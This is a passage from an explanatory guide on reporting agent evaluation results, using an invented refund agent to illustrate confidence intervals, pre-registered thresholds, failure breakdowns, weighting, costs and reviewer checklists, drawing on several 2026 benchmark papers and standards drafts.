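Passing the sequential test is also weaker evidence than passing the three-way rule. After 20 successes out of 20, the lower bound of Wilson's interval is only 83.9%. The result makes a pass rate of 90% much more plausible than 80%, but it doesn't show that the agent meets a 90% threshold. This is enough for a quick check after a small change to the instructions. For the first release of an agent that pays out money, the larger test is worth running. Either way, the cases should run in random order, because an agent could pass early if the easy ones came first.

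### The refund agent's verdicts

The refund team wrote three rules before the first scored run, and the agent must satisfy all of them. The team chose a lower threshold for explanations because a poor explanation usually leads to another email, while a wrong payment costs money.

| Rule | Result | 95% limits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success of at least 90% | 281 of 300, or 93.7% | 89.7% to 97.6% | Inconclusive |
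| No forbidden payment in the 75 trials that call for a refusal or handover | 0 of 75 | Below 3.9% at best | Met, but weak evidence of a low rate |
| Accurate explanations in at least 80% of trials | 80.9%, corrected for the judge's errors | 73.5% to 88.3% | Inconclusive |

In this table, a trial counts as an overall success if its payment and handover records are correct. The expected outcome for case 47 also requires the judge to approve the explanation. If every trial had to meet that requirement, the success rate could be at most 85.0%, because the judge passed only 255 of the 300 explanations. The write-up has to state which definition of success the 93.7% uses.

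The agent misses a pass on overall success by 0.3 points, and the result is inconclusive. It would be wrong to report it as a failure, since most of the interval lies above 90%, or as a pass with a footnote. If the agent's true rate is 93.7% and new cases vary as much as the old ones, the team would need about 140 cases for an 80% chance of a clear pass. The team could have calculated before the runs that 60 cases would probably give an inconclusive result for an agent this close to the threshold.

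The absence of forbidden payments is reassuring but limited evidence. Even if the 75 trials were independent, a true rate of 3.9% would produce no such payment 5% of the time, so the trials can't rule out a lower rate. The trials also cover only 15 cases. If the five trials of each case always turned out alike, the team would really have 15 observations, and the 3.9% would rise to about 18%. To show a rate below 1%, the team would need 299 different requests of this kind with no forbidden payment. Making the payment tool reject refunds after the deadline may take less work, and it would rule out that type of error.

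The verdict on explanations depends on whether the team corrects for the judge's errors. The uncorrected interval starts at 81.0% and would pass, but the corrected one extends below the required 80%. The plan specifies the corrected figure because the judge passes too many bad explanations. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) warns against deciding a release on an unvalidated judge score alone. In its customer service tests, judges about as strong as GPT-4.1 consistently passed trials that had failed, and most of the errors they missed occurred when the agent committed a change to the records. The refund team's payment checker covers those changes, but not the explanations.

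The two inconclusive results do not justify letting the agent work unsupervised. Under the team's plan, staff keep checking each request while the team prepares a new test.

### Changing the rules or adding trials afterwards

A result of 89.7% against a threshold of 90% is tempting to fix. If the team lowered the threshold to 89%, the agent would pass. The team could also leave the threshold alone and choose another interval:

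| Lower limit | Value | Verdict at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% interval for other cases of this kind, as planned | 89.7% | Inconclusive |
| One-sided 95% limit for other cases of this kind | 90.3% | Pass |
| Two-sided 95% interval for these 60 cases only | 91.3% | Pass |
| Wilson's formula with 150 trials | 88.6% | Inconclusive |

Each of these is defensible for some purpose. Chatrath and colleagues, for example, use one-sided limits because a release decision depends only on whether the rate could be too low. A one-sided 95% limit carries a 5% risk of overstating the agent's reliability, compared with 2.5% at the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval. But a team that picks the limit after seeing the results can get the verdict it wants, so it has to specify the limit in the dated plan.

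Thresholds sometimes need to change. For example, the shop may discover that staff catch more failures than it assumed, which would justify a lower threshold. The write-up should then include the verdict under the original threshold, along with the new threshold, the reason for the change and its date. The new threshold should apply to the next test.

Adding trials biases the verdict if a team adds them when it dislikes the result and stops when it likes it, even though more evidence is normally better. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is exactly at the threshold. With one planned look at a two-sided 95% interval, the agent has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the team looks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to about 7%. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that intervals may lose their validity when evaluators keep checking them and use the data to decide when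 to stop.

A team that wants the option to run more trials after seeing the results can plan to use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever the team stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops such sequences to reduce the number of queries. For the same number of trials, these intervals have to be wider than an ordinary confidence interval because they must stay valid even if the team checks the results repeatedly.

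*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian approach because its conclusions depend only on the data and the starting assumptions, not on why the team stopped testing. This is correct, but the approach doesn't limit how often a team that keeps checking its results will release an agent that falls short of the acceptable pass rate. The paper also warns that the method may fail if earlier results influence the choice of questions or if the model changes during the test. A confidence sequence is safer for a release decision, where the shop cares how often it makes such mistakes.

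The refund team planned to check the results only once, so it can't add ten cases to the 60 and recalculate. It can run a second test on new cases, with the size and rules fixed in advance, and base the new verdict on that test alone. Chatrath and colleagues require the same after any change to the system they tested. The write-up should report both tests, because a second attempt gives the agent another chance to pass by luck.

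## Presenting the results in summary tables

A verdict of "inconclusive" doesn't tell the shop which requests its refund agent gets wrong. For that, the write-up needs a table with a row for each group of test cases. The invented agent's results look like this:

| Group | Cases | Trials | Trials passed | Cases passed in all five trials | 95% interval | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
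| Ordinary refunds | 30 | 150 | 145 (96.7%) | 26 | 93.2% to 100% | None | None |
| Incomplete or unclear requests | 15 | 75 | 64 (85.3%) | 10 | 71.8% to 98.9% | None | None |
| Requests to refuse or hand over | 15 | 75 | 72 (96.0%) | 13 | 89.8% to 100% | None | None |
| Whole suite | 60 | 300 | 281 (93.7%) | 49 | 89.7% to 97.6% | 90% | Inconclusive |

A note under the table should define a pass. Here it means that the payment and handover records were correct at the end of the trial.

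The number of cases has its own column because a reader who saw only "75 trials" might not realize they cover 15 requests. Passes appear as both counts and percentages so readers can check the percentages or combine the groups differently. The next column shows how dependable the agent is. It passed 85.3% of its trials on unclear requests, but it passed every trial in only two thirds of those cases.

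The intervals estimate the pass rate on other requests of the same kind. The team calculated them from the case averages, as it did for the whole suite. For two groups, the formula gives an impossible upper limit above 100%, so the table caps it at 100%. The note should mention this, because it is a sign that the formula is crude for such small groups.

Only the last row has a threshold, because the team set 90% for the suite as a whole. If the team now required 90% from each group, it would be judging the unclear requests by a rule written after the runs. It can set group thresholds for the next test.

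The agent scored 11.3 points lower on the unclear requests than on the ordinary ones. The margin for new cases is about 14 points either way, so another 15 unclear requests might show no gap.

### Why the trials failed

The second table divides the 19 failures by cause:

| Cause | Ordinary refunds | Unclear requests | Refuse or hand over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not ask for a missing detail | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
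| Paid the wrong amount | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Reached the step limit | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Gave the wrong reason for a handover | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 3 | 19 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a failure breakdown as complete only if it names the categories, gives the number of failures in each, and links them to tasks or task types. A remark that the agent "sometimes misread the request" doesn't qualify. Of the eight agent benchmark papers in their audit, only the AgentBench paper met this standard.

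A less common cause of failure may need fixing first. If the agent had always asked for missing details and then succeeded, it would have passed 289 trials, or 96.3%. But wrong payments cost the shop money, and four of the five were on ordinary refunds, which are probably the most common requests in live use. The team should also check how the failures are spread across the cases. Nine of the 11 failures on unclear requests came from three cases, so there may be fewer separate problems than failures.

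Some failures fit two rows. An agent might guess the order instead of asking for the order number, and then pay the wrong amount. The refund team labels each failed trial only with the first mistake that made success impossible, so that the rows add up to 19.

The rule for labelling failures can change which problem looks biggest. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tests 16 agents on 555 tasks in simulated customer service and sales systems. It gives each failure one label by checking for possible faults in a fixed order, starting with missing or wrong actions. That category is the largest for all 16 agents, partly because it is checked first. Faults in the details of an action, such as a wrong amount or account, are the main label for only 5 to 14 failures per agent. The paper also counts every fault in 650 trials where the agent's reply was acceptable but its work wasn't. Of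 these trials, 508 had a missing action and 399 had wrong details, so wrong details were nearly as common as missing actions. A write-up can use either method, but it has to name the method and, for single labels, give the order in which faults were checked.

### What the overall rate is an average of

*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, explains its pass rate with a question: if someone picks a task at random and runs the agent once, what is the chance that it passes? The refund agent's 93.7% answers the same question for its suite, where half of the cases are ordinary refunds. The shop's customers may send a different mix. With other weights, the same 300 trials give these results:

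| Mix of requests | Ordinary | Unclear | Refuse or hand over | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the suite | 50% | 25% | 25% | 93.7% |
| All groups equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 92.7% |
| A guess at normal traffic | 90% | 5% | 5% | 96.1% |
| After Christmas, when people return gifts without an order number | 30% | 60% | 10% | 89.8% |

Adding 96.7%, 85.3% and 96.0% and dividing by three gives each type of request equal weight. This average is easy to calculate, but it suits the shop only if it receives equal numbers of each type, or cares equally about each type however often it occurs. To estimate how many customers get the right result, the team should take the weights from its records of real requests.

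Weights can also change the verdict. If the results are weighted by the guess at normal traffic, the interval runs from about 93% to 99%, and the agent would pass the 90% threshold. The team can't adopt those weights now that it has seen the results, but it can measure the real mix of traffic and write it into the plan for the next test.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *RubricAtlas* of how to check whether a ranking depends on the weights given to questions. They scored ten agents' research reports on Chinese financial topics, giving double weight to questions that call for deeper analysis. They fixed the weights before they looked at the agents' results, then tried several others. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first under most of these weightings, but GLM-5.3 led when only the questions common to most expert reports counted.

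In CRM-Agent-Bench, Claude Opus 5 ranks second and Claude Sonnet 4.6 third when every task counts equally. They swap places when each of the nine business areas counts equally, because the 18 sales tasks then count as much as the 125 customer support tasks. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and GPT-4.1 Nano tie at 64.3% with equal weight per task, but are almost 3 points apart with equal weight per business area.

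If some failures do much more damage than others, the weights should reflect the risk. The simplest way is to multiply each group's share of requests by its failure rate and the average cost of a failure. With the guess above for normal traffic and the shop's estimate of $35 per failure, the average loss per request handled is $1.05 from ordinary refunds, $0.26 from unclear requests and $0.07 from the last group. Ordinary refunds account for three quarters of the loss even though they have the highest pass rate. A better estimate would use a separate cost for each cause of failure, since a wrong reason for a handover does less harm than a wrong payment. The result belongs in its own column, in dollars, because a risk-weighted percentage would not show the share of customers the agent served correctly.

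### What the runs cost

The refund agent cost $0.18 per trial, or $54 for all 300 trials. These figures include the agent's model usage but exclude the simulated customer and the judge.

None of the eight agent papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited gives the cost of running the agents. Agents with similar scores can differ greatly in running time and cost. On *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for bugs in interactive software, Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of the tasks and Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5%, but Grok took an average of 12 minutes per task and Qwen took 102. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares leading agents that are tied on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among the four with list prices, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of them used the model with the highest price per token, so the cost per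 run needs to be measured rather than inferred from token prices.

Two teams can also calculate the cost of the same run differently. Banerjee and colleagues price every token at the list price and ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated text. This treats all models alike but doesn't predict anyone's bill. They give the date of the price list and print "n/a" for models they ran on their own machines, since a zero would make those models look free. A full run of the 555 tasks cost from $2.14 to $191.00, and the agent with the highest score cost $16.12.

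Some papers divide the total cost by the number of successes. For the refund agent this is $54 / 281, or about $0.19. An agent that cost $0.09 per trial and failed half the time would come out slightly cheaper, at $0.18, but it would be useless to the shop, so the table should also include the cost per trial and the pass rate. Computing is a minor expense for the refund agent. At $35 per failure, a failure rate of 19 in 300 would cost the shop about $2.22 per request, 12 times the cost of running the agent.

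### Comparisons with other versions and baselines

If the shop changes the model, a new pass rate beside the old one isn't enough. The table should also show how many cases each version passed that the other failed. In the first round of CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 459, which divide as follows:

| | Opus 5 passed | Opus 5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash passed | 414 | 50 |
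| Gemini 3.8 Flash failed | 45 | 46 |

The two agents had different results on 95 tasks, though their totals differ by only five. Banerjee and colleagues put Gemini's lead at 0.9 points, with an interval from 2.5 points behind to 4.3 ahead, so this round doesn't show which agent is better. Gemini also led two further rounds, by 3.2 and 2.6 points, which is stronger evidence, though all three rounds used the same tasks. The refund agent has five trials per case, so its team would list how many times each version succeeded on each case, such as 5 and 0.

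A baseline shows how much of the score an agent could get without any skill. The refund table could include rows for an agent that pays everyone (at most 75%), an agent that hands every request to staff (at most 50%), and, if the team has measured it, the staff's own score on the 60 requests.

The baseline also has to meet the same conditions as the agent. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a set of computer science research tasks, some agents score higher than the human reference solution but still fail, because a pass requires satisfying every measure at once. A table that compared only the scores would make those agents look better than the human solution.

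### Hidden denominators, excess decimals and colors

Percentages in the same table can have very different denominators. CRM-Agent-Bench checks for required actions in 529 tasks but for changes to protected records in only 45. Banerjee and colleagues print these counts with the pass rates. Readers need them because a column that covers 45 tasks doesn't measure performance on the other 510. Missing runs can also change the denominator. When one run in RubricAtlas failed, Wang and colleagues dropped its topic for all ten agents and compared them on the remaining 98 topics.

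Even with the right denominator, a high percentage may be misleading. Nemotron Super 3 had the best record in CRM-Agent-Bench for avoiding forbidden actions, which it did in 95.2% of the 165 tasks that had such rules. But it completed only 59.4% of those tasks and came 14th overall. An agent can easily avoid forbidden actions by doing little. The summary table should therefore show the refund agent's zero forbidden payments beside the 72 of 75 trials it passed in the same group.

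Decimals can suggest more precision than the data support. CRM-Agent-Bench prints scores such as 83.60%, but a single task is worth 0.18 points and an agent's scores typically varied by 0.5 to 2 points between rounds, so the second decimal is meaningless. For the refund agent, one trial is worth a third of a point, so one decimal is enough, and whole percentages would do for the groups. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) prints the standard deviation and the resolution of the measurement under each average, so readers can easily see how coarse the figures are.

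Color shading can make small differences look large. A table in CRM-Agent-Bench shades each agent's pass rate in each business area. Sales has 18 tasks, so pass rates of 88.9% and 94.4% get different shades even though they differ by only one task. Banerjee and colleagues print the percentage in every cell and the number of tasks above every column, so readers can work this out. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) has a figure that shows success rate by color and time by circle size, and gives the exact values in tables.

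Green and red also imply a threshold. If the refund team colored 85.3% red and 96.0% green, readers would think the first group had failed, though no group had a threshold. The word "inconclusive" is clearer than yellow, and readers can still understand it if they are color-blind or the table is printed in black and white.

### From the headline figure to the single case

A reader may meet the refund agent's score far from its table, perhaps in a slide with the label "refund benchmark". Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, propose that every score carry a path with five levels:

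| Level | What it names | A mathematics score for GPT-5 | A refund agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH | Customer service |
| Composite | A published collection that includes the benchmark, if any | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 | Refund suite, version 1 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics | Unclear requests |
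| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | Average pass rate over five trials |

The mathematics example starts from the sentence "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", which could refer to several datasets and scoring methods. A reader can use the path to tell whether two scores measure the same thing.

The path doesn't explain every difference between scores. Three organizations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and Reuel and colleagues suspect that different setups caused the spread. The path names neither the scaffold nor the model's settings, so an agent's score also needs a link to the run record, as well as the name of any LLM judge. In RubricAtlas, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.5 out of 100 with one judge and 50.6 with another. Wang and colleagues print both scores side by side and warn that absolute scores depend on the judge.

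Developers need to get from the totals to the individual test cases. *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available* (Gilboa, 2026) describes a table with a row for each test case and a column for each evaluation method. A summary panel shows the totals, and clicking a case opens the agent's full response with each evaluator's result and explanation.

The rows contain information that the totals omit. The refund agent's records were correct in 281 trials, and the judge passed 255 explanations. Based on these totals, anywhere from 236 to 255 trials (78.7% to 85.0%) could have passed both checks, and only the individual results show the exact number. The refund team would have to adapt the format slightly, because with five trials per case, a cell should contain "4 of 5" instead of "pass".

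### A good published table

*TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy et al., 2026) tested agents on 100 decisions in early drug research, with three attempts at each. Its main table has 16 rows, and these are the first three. Pi and Claude Code are scaffolds.

| Model and scaffold | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | At least twice | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Pi | 59.3% (178/300; 51.1–67.6) | 72 | 65 | 41 |
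| GPT-5.5 in Pi | 55.3% (166/300; 47.0–63.6) | 74 | 51 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 54.7% (164/300; 45.9–63.4) | 65 | 59 | 40 |

The first column names the scaffold because the score depends on it as well as on the model. The second gives the number of passes and an interval that treats the three attempts at each task as related. Attempts that crashed or ran out of time count as failures among the 300. The last three columns show that GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts on as many tasks as the leader did, although it had 12 fewer passes in total.

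Readers can check the arithmetic, because the last three columns must add up to the number of passes. A task with three passes is counted in all three columns, a task with two passes in two of them, and a task with one pass in one. In the first row, 72 + 65 + 41 = 178, and the other 15 rows add up too.

The table omits cost, which appears only in a separate figure. Readers may also treat any two agents whose intervals overlap as equal, which is too cautious when both attempted the same tasks. For example, the intervals for Opus 4.8 in its two scaffolds overlap heavily, but when Le and colleagues compared the scaffolds task by task across three Opus models, Pi was ahead by 4.4 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8.

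The total also hides the results on an important group of seven tasks, which involve deciding whether to advance or drop a drug candidate, or which option to prioritize. Le and colleagues could compare all 11 models in Pi on six of these, and the agent with the best overall score came last, with 4 passes in 18 attempts. Six tasks are too few to establish a ranking, but this result is reason enough for a drug company not to choose an agent for such decisions by its overall score.

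### The sentences under the table

The sentence under a table should state the result, the agent and the cases, and rule out the most likely misreadings, because many readers will copy that sentence and ignore the table. Le and colleagues, for example, warn against using their results for claims about clinical trials or other kinds of drugs. *FlyAOC* (2026), which tests agents on maintaining a scientific database about fruit flies, describes small gaps between agents only as patterns in the estimates and doesn't name a best agent.

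A hurried author might write this about the refund agent:

> The refund agent handles 93.7% of customer requests correctly, exceeds our 90% requirement and never makes forbidden payments.

The 93.7% applies to test cases, half of which are harder than ordinary requests. "Correctly" would lead most readers to assume that the agent also explained its decisions well, which the figure doesn't cover. The lower limit of the interval is under 90%, and 75 trials can't establish "never". The results support a longer version:

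> On October 5 and 6, 2026, the refund agent (code version `4e7a91c`, model `examplemodel-2026-08-14`) left correct payment and handover records in 281 of 300 trials, or 93.7%. It attempted 60 test requests five times each: 30 ordinary, 15 unclear, and 15 that it had to refuse or hand over. The 95% interval for other requests in the same mix is 89.7% to 97.6%, so we can't yet say whether the agent meets our 90% threshold. Its most common mistake was failing to ask for missing details. It made no forbidden payments in the 75 trials that called for a refusal or handover, but the true rate could still be several percent. The 93.7% doesn't measure the quality of the agent's explanations or estimate the share of live requests it would handle correctly.

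## Checking a finished write-up

A reviewer of the refund agent's write-up has to check both what is missing from it and whether the test was any good, because a write-up's completeness doesn't show how good the test was. Two audits from 2026 show how much published evaluations leave out, though both have flaws that a reviewer should know about before quoting them.

### Two audits of published evaluations

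Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older, static sets of questions or programming problems. A paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none on each of five fields:

| Field | What the paper has to give | Mean, agent papers | Mean, static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Versions of the benchmark and evaluator, and the number of tasks | 0.56 | 1.00 |
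| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, prompt, tools, limits and software image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or price | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Categories, with counts linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers identified its environment by a digest. Every zero came from an omission and not from a false statement.

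One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the study a pilot and accept that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. Some of the scoring is inconsistent. MBPP, a set of programming problems, gets full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used for training, but SWE-bench gets zero even though its paper reports training time. If MBPP also got zero, the static mean would fall from 0.66 to 0.59.

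Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly blame the gap between the two groups on the scaffold field, which applies only to agents. But in their table, the agent papers score higher on that field than they do overall, so removing it would lower their mean from 0.38 to 0.36 and widen the gap. The gap is probably real, but the 0.38 mean covers only eight papers that introduced benchmarks and excludes the many later reports of scores on them.

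Reuel and colleagues covered far more results by using software to collect them from leaderboards, evaluation tools and volunteers. Their abstract gives totals of 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the main text gives 101,955 and 12. The two totals for results differ by only about 0.1%, but the headline percentage is a share of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, rather than of either total. Of those combinations, 48,698, or 96.5%, lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

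For most tests, the basic settings are the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. Agent tests need three more fields, including the evaluation plan and the limits on a run. Those two were missing from every agent entry. In 180 cases, the platform had results for the same model and benchmark from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

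These figures cover only what reached the platform's database. A developer may have published a setting in a document that the software didn't collect, so the 96.5% figure is better evidence of what is publicly available in a usable form than of everything developers have disclosed.

The other headline figure needs more caution. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only three of 28 documentation fields (10.7%) filled in. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a description in the database. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description have 93% of the fields filled in, and the rest have 11%. The low median seems to reflect how many benchmarks have no description in this database, rather than how complete a typical description is.

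Neither audit measures whether authors admit to faults in their tests, but Zhu and colleagues, who developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, found no acknowledgement of weaknesses in eight of the ten benchmarks they checked. A reviewer should be suspicious of a write-up that lists no weaknesses.

### Which guidance covers agents

A reviewer who wants an official standard for agent evaluations will mostly find drafts. The closest is AI 800-2, which NIST released for comment in January 2026. It covers evaluations of language models and agents, from choosing objectives to reporting results. In its comment on the draft, Princeton University points out that AI 800-2 concentrates on what models can do, and asks NIST to make reliability an objective too. Reliability is at least as important as capability for a refund agent.

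NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. The final version may have a different number, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on a different draft, uses the new number SP 2400-801. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a further draft, AI 200-2, on how organizations can design their own assessments of AI systems, including agents.

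The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is finished but formally excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. It says many of its practices apply to agents anyway, and refers readers to NIST's draft and to work by METR, Rabanser and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues for the rest. At a meeting in Seoul that month, network members discussed open questions about evaluating agents, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

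The same guidance mentions the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not come from a fault in the test, it must hold outside the test, and others must be able to reproduce it. The code is for companies that develop general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a company that only builds an agent on one.

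Researchers have also proposed report formats, two of which have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of each new model's languages, abilities, safety tests and scores. It has no fields for a scaffold, tools or limits. Reuel and colleagues compare their platform, Evaluation Cards, with 15 other formats and tools, including STREAM, which they class as a partial reporting framework with no format for data from individual runs. A team that used STREAM for an agent would still need a run record.

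*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends that domain experts write or specify the tasks for a new suite, and that its results help diagnose failures instead of giving only an average.

| Guidance | Scope | Status | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft, January 2026 | Yes |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing assessments of any AI system | Draft, August 2026 | Yes |
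| NAAIMES guidance | Running existing automated tests | Published July 2026 | Formally excluded, though much of it applies |
| EU code | Evaluations by developers of general-purpose models | Code of practice | Not written for customers' agents |
| EvalCards | Summary for a model release | Research proposal, November 2025 | No specific fields |
| Evaluation Cards | Public results, with descriptions of benchmarks | Working platform, June 2026 | Three extra fields |
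| STREAM | Contents of an evaluation report | Reporting framework | Unclear from the comparison by Reuel and colleagues |
| *How to Create a Benchmark* | Designing agent benchmarks | Paper, December 2026 | Yes |

For now, a reviewer of an agent evaluation has to combine several of these. The five fields Moghadasi and Ghaderi use are a quick way to start.

### Scoring the refund agent's write-up

Here is how the invented refund agent's write-up does on the five fields:

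| Field | What the write-up contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version 1 of the suite and the evaluators, all 60 cases, no partial credit | 1 |
| Scaffold and environment | Code version with the full prompt, four tools, three limits and an image digest | 1 |
| Model settings | Exact version, provider, dates, temperature, reasoning effort and five trials per case | 1 |
| Cost | $0.18 per trial, but no price list or date, and token counts only in the logs | 0.5 |
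| Failure breakdown | Four causes, with counts for each group of cases | 1 |
| Mean | | 0.90 |

The team can fix the cost field by reporting the token counts. The team should also state whether the model's provider offers a seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. The description of the field asks for a seed, but the scoring rules don't require one for full marks.

A score of 0.90 shows that another team could try to repeat the test, but not that the test was worth repeating. None of the five fields covers why the team chose its cases, how accurate the judge is, how uncertain the pass rate is or where the threshold came from. The write-up would still score 0.90 if the team had deleted every interval and picked its threshold after seeing the results.

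### Questions for the reviewer

The following questions fill those gaps. The early ones come first because a bad answer to one of them can make the rest irrelevant. For example, if the test cases don't match the claim, the precision of the pass rate hardly matters.

| | Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What decision is the evaluation for, and what claim should it support? | The claim is about "customer service", but every case is about refunds. |
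| 2 | When did the team fix the cases, rules and threshold? | The plan has no date, or the first scored run is older than the plan. |
| 3 | What counts as a success? | The headline figure uses an easier definition than the test cases do. |
| 4 | Where did the cases come from, and which ones did the team reject? | The write-up calls the cases "representative" but names no population or sampling rule. |
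| 5 | Could an agent pass without doing the work? | Nobody tried an agent that does nothing or always takes the same action. |
| 6 | How often is the evaluator wrong? | The only evidence is a high rate of agreement, with no separate figures for good and bad work. |
| 7 | Could another team set up the same run? | The write-up gives a model alias, a movable image tag or "default settings". |
| 8 | What happened to every planned trial? | The totals differ between tables, and nobody explains the missing trials. |
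| 9 | Who read the transcripts, and how did they choose them? | Staff read only the failures, then changed some of them to passes. |
| 10 | How uncertain is the pass rate for new cases? | There is no interval, or the interval treats repeated trials as separate cases. |
| 11 | Does the verdict follow from the rule in the plan? | The write-up reports a pass although the interval includes values below the threshold. |
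| 12 | Which weaknesses does the team admit? | It admits none, or only that "AI can make mistakes". |
| 13 | Can the team produce the records for a passed trial that the reviewer picks? | The transcript is gone, or the saved payment records don't match it. |

A reviewer can answer most of these questions from the write-up in an hour or two, but the last one requires access to the logs. That question is worth insisting on, because a team can answer the other twelve well even if its evaluator scored trials wrongly.

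The refund agent's write-up answers most of the questions well, but two answers should delay approval. The more serious problem is the definition of success, because the headline 93.7% doesn't measure whether the agent gave the explanations that cases such as 47 require. An agent that does nothing could therefore pass those cases, a fault the team had already corrected in the expected outcome.

With explanations included, the pass rate can be at most 85.0%, which is below the 90% threshold. The team should count the trials that passed both checks and report that figure beside the 93.7%. It should also state which definition of a pass the dated plan used for the threshold. If the plan used the full expected outcomes, a verdict of "inconclusive" is too favorable.

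The other problem is that the evidence for the judge's accuracy is incomplete. The write-up reports that staff labeled 200 explanations, but not how many people labeled each one or how often they agreed. If staff members often disagreed about the same explanation, some of the judge's apparent errors might be labeling errors. The team may already have this information, in which case they could add it as a row in a table.

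### Forms that nobody fills in

Documentation takes time, and people tend to skip it. Reuel and colleagues point out that few people have adopted forms completed by hand, which duplicate work developers already do for model cards. Their own platform's field for whether a benchmark is still maintained relies on voluntary information and is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Dhar and colleagues try to solve this with a card that covers only tests the developer has already run and doesn't require any particular benchmark. They also answer developers who worry that uneven results will hurt their reputation. They argue that regulators may soon require disclosure anyway, and that readers benefit from seeing what a developer hasn't tested. These replies are reasonable, but Dhar and colleagues haven't tested whether developers would use the card.

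Their attempt to fill in a card for OLMo 2, an unusually open language model, shows why it is better to record details during the evaluation. They often had to search other papers and websites to learn which metric a score used. The model's safety result was a single average over six datasets, so they could not tell how the model did on any particular risk.

Software can do much of the recording. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide additions of about 30 lines for two existing agent scaffolds. These additions save the settings, costs and results to a file at the end of each run. After the initial setup, this takes almost no extra work, and the team can later use the file to check what produced a given score. Someone still needs to read the file, because the accompanying checker tests only whether required fields exist and have the right type, so it would accept a temperature of 999.

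Software can also extract information from existing documents. Evaluation Cards uses a language model to write benchmark descriptions from papers and code repositories, then checks the facts. The check can't detect important omissions, and no extraction tool can recover a setting that nobody wrote down. Saving settings during the run is therefore more dependable than extracting them later.

Neither method can explain the choices behind an evaluation. A program can record that the refund suite has 15 unclear requests and that the threshold is 90%, but a person has to explain why. The refund team should let software write the run record and write the purpose, the choice of cases, the expected outcomes and the threshold itself. These sections change less often than the settings do, so the team can reuse most of the text in the next evaluation.

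### Test cases that must stay private

If the shop published all 60 requests with their expected outcomes, later models could be trained on them, and fraudsters could learn which stories the agent accepts. But Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that keeping methods, code and data private makes it harder for others to scrutinize an evaluation or build on it.

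Different readers can receive different amounts of detail. The refund team could publish the coverage table, the sampling rule, the scoring rules, the results for each group and a few complete examples it no longer uses. A buyer or auditor could read all 60 cases under a confidentiality agreement. The team could also publish a digest of the case file, as it does for the software image. An auditor who later receives the file can then confirm that nobody has changed it since the team published the digest.

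A digest can't show that the test cases are good, so public readers still have to trust the auditor about that. The write-up should list who has seen the full suite and what they checked. Confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold a customer's request, but not the number of cases, the threshold or the evaluator's error rates, since none of these would help an agent cheat.

### Complete reports of bad tests

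Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that a paper could score 1 on every field and still describe a test with the wrong benchmark or a contaminated training set. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so their platform gives no grades and sets no passing score. Dhar and colleagues describe a similar danger with regulation, where a company can meet a legal duty by disclosing something incomplete or flattering.

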